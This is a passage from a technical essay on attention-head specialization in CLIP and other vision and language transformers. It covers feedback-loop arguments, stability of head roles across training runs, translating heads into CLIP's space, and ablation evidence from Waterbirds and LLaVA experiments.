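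The losses improved the separation of objects from the background, but reduced ImageNet accuracy with a trained linear classifier from 82.6 to 81.8 percent. The need to add them suggests that ordinary training does little to encourage such a sharp division of heads by location.

This result isn't evidence that CLIP's roles arise in the same way, because nobody chose color or shape in advance for CLIP's heads. The losses behind this result select heads by where they attend and train them on that region. This builds in a feedback loop, in which a head that already attends more to the upper left is trained further to represent it. Only the assignment of regions to heads is left to chance, and the researchers can't predict it before training.

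Where a head attends and what it passes on also depend on different parts of the head. A head that always attends to the upper left could pass on both color and shape from there, and a color head could collect color from anywhere. The same model could therefore divide its heads by both place and property. The researchers report that DINOv2 heads already specialize in different content and continue to do so with the added losses, but their entropy measurements cover only the division by place.

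### Could the feedback loop operate in a head?

A branch in InceptionV1 has early and late filters that can adapt to each other, whereas an attention head has no second layer of its own. But the head's value weights are useful only in combination with its output weights, and its query weights only in combination with its key weights.

We can estimate how these weights would interact by reducing each set to a single number: $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$. As long as the attention scores are small, the extent to which the head favors certain patches is roughly proportional to $qk$, and the amount it passes on from each patch is proportional to $vo$. The head's contribution from the favored patches therefore includes the product

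$$q\,k\,v\,o.$$

Each of the four weights grows in proportion to the product of the other three, as in a linear path with four layers. A head that starts slightly better at attending to an object and passing on its color could then increase its lead. If attention stayed even, only $vo$ would remain, and the lead would stay proportionally the same, as in a path with two layers. By this estimate, a loop can operate in a head only if attention is selective. Real heads have thousands of weights and an optimizer that may behave differently, so this is only an argument that the mechanism is possible.

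Even so, the loop might group properties by where they occur in the image rather than by similarity. All 64 value numbers in a head share the same attention weights, so a head that has learned to attend to an object has an advantage in passing on any property of that object. The object's shape and texture might then end up in one head, and the color of the background in another. CLIP's location and letter heads fit this prediction, because backgrounds and written words occupy particular patches. The color heads fit less well, since objects and backgrounds both have color.

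A loop could also form between heads in successive layers. If a head in layer 21 writes color to one direction of the residual stream, a head in layer 22 can learn to read it, which makes the earlier head's output more useful. CLIP has clear color heads in layers 21, 22 and 23, but the text labels cover only direct effects, so they can't show whether these heads supply each other or each draw color independently from earlier layers. Any later head can also read what the layer 21 head writes, so color isn't confined to such a chain, whereas the early filters of a branch can supply only their own branch.

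To test whether color and shape heads depend on mutual adjustment between attention and content, researchers could train a CLIP model with its query and key weights frozen at their random starting values. If clear color and shape heads still formed, that adjustment would not be necessary for them. To test for a chain, researchers could check at intervals during training whether the weights connecting two color heads grow before both heads have clear roles.

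### Would the division exist without separate heads?

Unbranched networks already separate color from black-and-white in their weights, which suggests that branches may only make an existing structure visible. A comparable test for heads would have to vary the number of heads while keeping the data and the layer's total width the same.

In small models, the task seems to limit how many useful roles there are. In one of the simple problems that Brokman and Gilboa studied, the number of active branches stayed almost constant as they added more. Sagitova and colleagues likewise needed only about one head per signal. Additional heads can still make individual ones more distinct, since some heads moved further from the average direction when they increased the number of heads from two to eight. But both tasks were far simpler than matching images with captions, and Sagitova and colleagues chose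 the number of signals themselves.

One way to test why heads specialize in CLIP would be to train otherwise identical models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer, each from several random starts. If the division of roles comes from the images and captions, the roles should be related across models. For example, a head for color and texture in the 4-head model might correspond to separate color and texture heads in the 16-head model. If the division comes from the heads themselves, models with different numbers of heads could divide the same properties in unrelated ways. The comparison would need to measure each property across the whole layer, because five text descriptions cover much less of a head with 256 dimensions than of one with 64.

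A model with one head per layer would be the closest equivalent of an unbranched network. Researchers could look for groups in its value and output weights, much as Voss and colleagues did with convolutional weights. If they found separate groups for color and shape, that would be strong evidence that the division doesn't require separate heads. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a single head must draw every property from the same patches, and the division may depend on drawing different properties from different patches.

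Sharing some weights between heads could separate these causes. If all heads had the same value and output weights but different queries and keys, they could differ only in where they attend, so any remaining color or shape roles would have to come from selecting different patches. If the heads instead shared their queries and keys, they would act as one wide head, and separate roles would have no benefit. Counting the clear roles in such a model would show how many can arise without serving any purpose.

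## Do the same head roles appear in other models?

Some roles, especially location, also appear in vision transformers trained without captions, though more in groups of components than in single heads. We know much less about whether CLIP would develop the same roles if retrained from new random weights.

### Retraining from another random seed

Two literature searches, neither exhaustive, found no study that matches CLIP's heads between training runs. In Tamura's experiment on branches, a color division appeared in the first layer of 12 out of 16 networks.

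The closest evidence on heads comes from language models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small GPT-style model, most of them 50 times each from different random weights. They compared heads by their attention patterns. For head $i$ in run $m$, they looked for the most similar head $j$ in the same layer of every other run $n$, and averaged the results over all $N-1$ other runs:

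$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\cos\big(A_i^m(p),A_j^n(p)\big).$$

Here $A(p)$ is a head's table of attention weights for prompt $p$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of 100 prompts. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle.

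A high score doesn't prove that a distinctive role has reappeared. If all the heads in a layer attend to nearly the same tokens, each will have a close match in every run. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in the same layer, while those in the middle layers are the most distinct. Scores may therefore dip in the middle layers partly because distinct heads are harder to match.

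Switching from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely changed performance. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, although Bali and colleagues measured it with a different similarity score, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. We would expect the residual stream to be more stable if each run learns much the same information but divides it differently among its heads.

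*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares the roles of attention heads in four training runs of a small language model. Every run had a head that attends to the current token, at least one that attends to the previous token and at least one induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Two runs had one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two had two of each. The positions of the heads also differed between runs. For example, the induction head was head 0 of the second layer in one run and head 6 in another.

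If CLIP behaves similarly, a retrained model would have color heads again, but perhaps three instead of five. A comparison based on text labels could miss a partial match. Researchers could instead compute the dot products between a head's contributions to a fixed set of images, after subtracting the average contribution:

$$K_{ab}=\langle c(I_a),c(I_b)\rangle,\qquad \mathrm{similarity}(K,K')=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}K'_{ab}}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert}.$$

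The joint spaces of two runs may be rotated relative to each other, but rotation doesn't change the dot products within each space. The same calculation works for the summed output of several heads, so it could also detect a group that reappears in the second run even though its individual heads don't.

### CLIP models of other sizes and data

Heads labeled for color or location occur in CLIP models of different sizes from both OpenAI and OpenCLIP, although the share of heads with consistent descriptions ranges from 7 of 48 to 36 of 64. In the Waterbirds test, removing location heads made OpenCLIP models of three sizes rely less on the background.

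These models differ in starting weights as well as in size or data, so we can't tell which difference changed the roles. The researchers also ran TextSpan on every model with the same list of candidate sentences, which makes the same kinds of label likely to reappear.

### Labeling models that have no text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so their heads can't be compared directly with sentences. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) translated the heads' outputs into CLIP's joint image-text space. They studied CLIP and five other models. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained to classify labeled ImageNet photographs, DINO was trained on ImageNet without labels, and DINOv2 was trained without labels on a larger image collection.

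The first step is to write each model's representation as a sum. This is harder than for CLIP because Swin, for example, merges patches between layers, and MaxViT combines attention with convolution. The RepDecompose algorithm automates this step by working backward through the model's computations from the final representation. At a linear step, such as multiplication by a matrix, it applies the step to each part separately. Where the model adds or joins several pieces, it splits the total into those pieces. It stops when it reaches a nonlinear step. This gives the direct contribution $c_i$ of every attention head and MLP block.

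The second step gives each component its own linear map $f_i$ into the joint space. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^\top f_i-I\rVert_F,$$

where $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's representation of the same image. The first term makes the translated sum point in the same direction as CLIP's representation. The second keeps each map close to orthogonal, which means that it can rotate vectors but hardly stretch them.

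Without this restriction, the map could change a head's role. Suppose a head's output varies three times as much with shape as with texture. A map that stretched the texture direction tenfold would make the head look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require that if one vector is longer than another, it stays longer after mapping, whether the two come from the same component or different ones. They prove that only maps with $f_i^\top f_i=kI$, with the same $k$ for all components, meet this requirement.

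### How far can we trust the translated labels?

Balasubramanian and colleagues could check the translation on DeiT because its classifier has a vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each component, they used TextSpan to choose ten categories from DeiT's own vectors, then chose ten again after translation, from CLIP's vectors for the category names. On average, only 18.5 percent of the categories matched exactly. The figure was 8 percent with one unrestricted map shared by all components and 15.5 percent with separate maps but no orthogonality term, so most of the improvement came from using separate maps.

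Two random sets of ten categories would agree on about 1 percent, so the translation preserves information. Exact matching is also a strict test, since it gives no credit for related categories. For one component, DeiT's own list consisted mostly of furniture and interiors, such as a wardrobe, a desk and a bathtub. The translated list had three exact matches, and its filing cabinet and bookstore fit the same theme. But it also included a red wolf, a snorkel and a type of mushroom, which would make the role much harder to recognize. There is no such match rate for the other models.

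The mismatch has a possible cause in the training objective, which checks only the sum of the translated contributions. Suppose two heads both carry the signal $r$, which measures how red an image is, along directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of their own model. Let $u$ be CLIP's direction for red and $w$ a perpendicular direction for dogs. Training could then arrive at

$$f_1(u_1)=\cos\varphi\;u+\sin\varphi\;w,\qquad f_2(u_2)=\cos\varphi\;u-\sin\varphi\;w.$$

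Both maps preserve vector length, and the translated sum, $2r\cos\varphi\,u$, points exactly toward red. But if $\varphi$ is more than 45 degrees, each head on its own seems to vary more with dogs than with redness. When more heads carry the same information, there are more ways for the maps to mislabel them.

### Do components and features match one to one?

Often they don't, according to Balasubramanian and colleagues. One component can encode several features, and one feature can need several components. They therefore gave every pair of component and feature a score instead of assigning each component a role. To score components for "pattern", for example, they took texts such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern" and found perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that span the texts' vectors. The score of component $i$ is

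$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{corr}\Big(\langle f_i(c_i),b_j\rangle,\ \big\langle\textstyle\sum_m f_m(c_m),b_j\big\rangle\Big),$$

with the correlation taken over ImageNet images. A component scores high if it varies along these directions in step with the whole representation.

To test the score, the researchers also ranked components by how closely each one's similarity to the texts followed CLIP's. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for MaxViT. This agreement supports the formula but not the labels, because both rankings use the same translated contributions, so any errors in the maps would affect both.

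Correlation also ignores the size of a head's contribution, so a head that adds very little information about location can score as high as one that supplies most of it. A long list of high-scoring components may therefore make a feature look more evenly spread than it is.

The researchers found that single components of Swin and MaxViT don't respond strongly to any feature, but do encode features in combination. To find images that share a property, they typically combined about nine components in these models and about three in the others. But they divided Swin into 134 components and MaxViT into 156, compared with 65 each for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, so each group makes up a similar share of its model's components, 5 to 7 percent. Features may appear more spread out in Swin and MaxViT partly because the researchers divided those models more finely.

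A separate experiment supports redundancy without relying on text labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the contributions of more and more layers with their averages, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, replacing the last few layers' contributions reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. In the four models trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers' contributions were replaced, and MaxViT lost almost no accuracy when this was done to its last four layers.

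DINO belongs to this gradual group even though it was trained without labels, so the training images may matter more than the labels. However, the test measured accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset these four models were trained on. The result shows that information about ImageNet's categories is spread over many layers, but information about color or shape may not be.

### Evidence that these roles exist outside CLIP

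Individual translated labels are unreliable, so the best evidence comes from tests in which the selected components have a measurable effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the scores to choose components that respond most strongly to one feature, then used those components to search for images in the model's own space, without the maps. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, while searching with the "fabric" components returned other bags of similar glossy material.

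The researchers conclude that the translation into CLIP's space doesn't create the specialization. This inference is reasonable, since a bad choice of components would be unlikely to separate pattern from fabric. But their evidence is a set of selected examples, and they tuned the number of components for each image.

They also repeated the Waterbirds test. In each model, they averaged out the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after. The last column is the difference in accuracy between landbirds on land and landbirds on water.

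| Model | Training | Worst-group accuracy | Landbird gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | ImageNet with labels | 73.3 → 81.5 | 20.4 → 9.4 |
| Swin | ImageNet with labels | 83.4 → 87.1 | 10.1 → 7.1 |
| MaxViT | ImageNet with labels | 77.7 → 81.4 | 19.3 → 12.9 |
| DINO | ImageNet without labels | 80.0 → 91.1 | 15.0 → 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | Other images without labels | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.9 → 1.9 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 11.3 |

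The gap narrowed in all six models, so groups of components that carry background information exist in models trained with and without captions. However, the researchers did not run a control in which they removed ten random components. This matters because random removals also raised worst-group accuracy in two of the three CLIP models that Gandelsman and colleagues tested. In CLIP, the gap also narrowed partly because accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 94.8 to 85.7 percent.

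### Heads in models that generate text

Basile and colleagues looked for head roles in generative models, which don't need CLIP's text encoder. A generative model's output matrix has one vector for each word or word fragment the model can produce, and these vectors replace TextSpan's sentences. The matching-pursuit method selects these vectors one at a time, much as TextSpan selects sentences.

In the language model Mistral-7B, the first five words chosen for one head were December, July, April, October and February. For another, they were British, American, European, German and English. To test such roles, the researchers ranked heads by how much of their variation country names could explain. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model answered trivia questions.

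Reversing eight heads, 0.8 percent of the total, clearly reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually as more heads were reversed. Reversing ten random sets of heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen more simply, by their average score for country names, harmed performance on both kinds of question equally. Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, since it changes the model's running sum by twice the head's output.

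The researchers repeated the experiment on LLaVA and three other models that answer questions about images. This table gives accuracy after reversing 16 heads, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy:

| Model | Handwritten digits, selected heads | Handwritten digits, random heads | Textures, selected heads | Textures, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 28 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
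| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 26 | 101 | 76 | 98 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1 | 99 | 23 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 100 | 44 | 81 |

All four models depend on a small group of heads to name digits, but this dependence varies more across models for textures. In the smaller LLaVA model, the researchers had to reverse 32 heads to reduce texture accuracy to 58 percent of its original level.

The heads also affect what LLaVA writes about a picture. Reversing 16 color heads reduced the number of color words in its captions to 18 percent of the usual number, while a measure of caption quality stayed at 91 percent. Multiplying the outputs of 32 color heads by five more than doubled the number of color words.

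These heads are in the language part of the models, not in the image encoder. Basile and colleagues selected them by their output at image patches but reversed them at every position, including where the model generates its answer. A "digit" head may therefore be needed to generate the word "seven" rather than to recognize a 7 in the image. The results are good evidence that heads with related roles recur across generative models, but weak evidence about CLIP's image heads.

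### Foreground and background heads

Some researchers have looked for a role that requires no words at all. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* measures how well a head's attention separates objects from the background. For each head $h$ and image, the researchers calculated the probability $a_h$ that a random foreground patch receives more attention than a random background patch. The SHS-Index is the average of

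$$\max(a_h,\,1-a_h)$$

over all images, layers and heads. It is 0.5 if attention doesn't separate the two at all, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

The scores depend more on the design of the attention layers than on whether a model learned from captions. Eleven image encoders that let every patch attend to all the others scored between 0.610 and 0.648. Five that mostly restrict attention to small windows scored between 0.584 and 0.586, although four of these are versions of one model. DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained without captions, scored 0.626 and 0.642, and SigLIP2, trained with captions, scored 0.638.

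The index has two weaknesses as a measure of roles. A head that favors the foreground in half of the images and the background in the rest can score as high as a consistent one, although the researchers separately report that heads were consistent in the images they examined. The index also ignores which of the two a head favors, so a model in which all heads favor the foreground can score as high as one in which some favor the foreground and others the background. The second problem is a realistic possibility, since *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) reports that DINO attends mainly to foreground objects, even from a background patch, and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* shows that DINOv2's heads mostly concentrate on the center of the image.

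The researchers also trained eight versions of an image encoder, each with a small language model, that differed only in their attention design. Versions with a higher index did better on 22 benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.858 (95 percent interval 0.51 to 0.98). They caution that the result comes from one random seed, one stage of training and a small language model, and that it doesn't show cause and effect. Within a single run, the relation was reversed. Between 2,000 and 8,000 training steps, the index of the full-attention version fell from 0.627 to 0.606 while its average benchmark score rose from 21.4 to 39.2.

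### Do captions create roles or only reveal them?

CLIP's training favors heads with roles that language can name, because it matches images to captions, which often mention colors, places, numbers and written words. A head that represents red along the text vector for "red" directly improves that matching. DINO trains without text, so it doesn't reward heads for aligning with words, but its heads may still need to represent color or location to tell images apart.

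Captions clearly aren't necessary for location roles, because removing location components had the expected effect in all five models trained without captions. AlexNet and InceptionV1 also separated color from black-and-white without captions. In these cases, the simplest explanation is that CLIP's text encoder makes roles easier to detect.

Counting and letter heads may be different because a caption can mention how many dogs are in an image or what a sign says. An ImageNet label is the same for one dog or three, and it rarely depends on the words on a sign. Balasubramanian and colleagues scored color, texture, animals, people, location, pattern, shape and fabric, but not counting or letters, so we can't tell from their results whether models trained without captions have heads for either.

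The training task changes where heads attend. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that in the later layers, attention in CLIP and in a label-trained model matched the main objects much less well than in models trained without labels or captions. But heads that attend to different places can still pass on the same properties, so this finding doesn't show whether captions affect roles such as color.

Text-based methods are also biased toward roles with names. If a DINO head responded to something captions seldom mention, such as distance from the camera, we would probably classify it as having "no clear role".

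A fairer comparison would use two transformers of the same design, trained on the same images, one with captions and one without. Researchers could then show both models pictures that differ in a single property, such as one mug in ten colors, and measure how much each head's output changes. If color were concentrated in fewer heads in the model trained with captions, that would suggest captions help create the color role. Training a third model on captions without color words would test whether the effect depends on those words.
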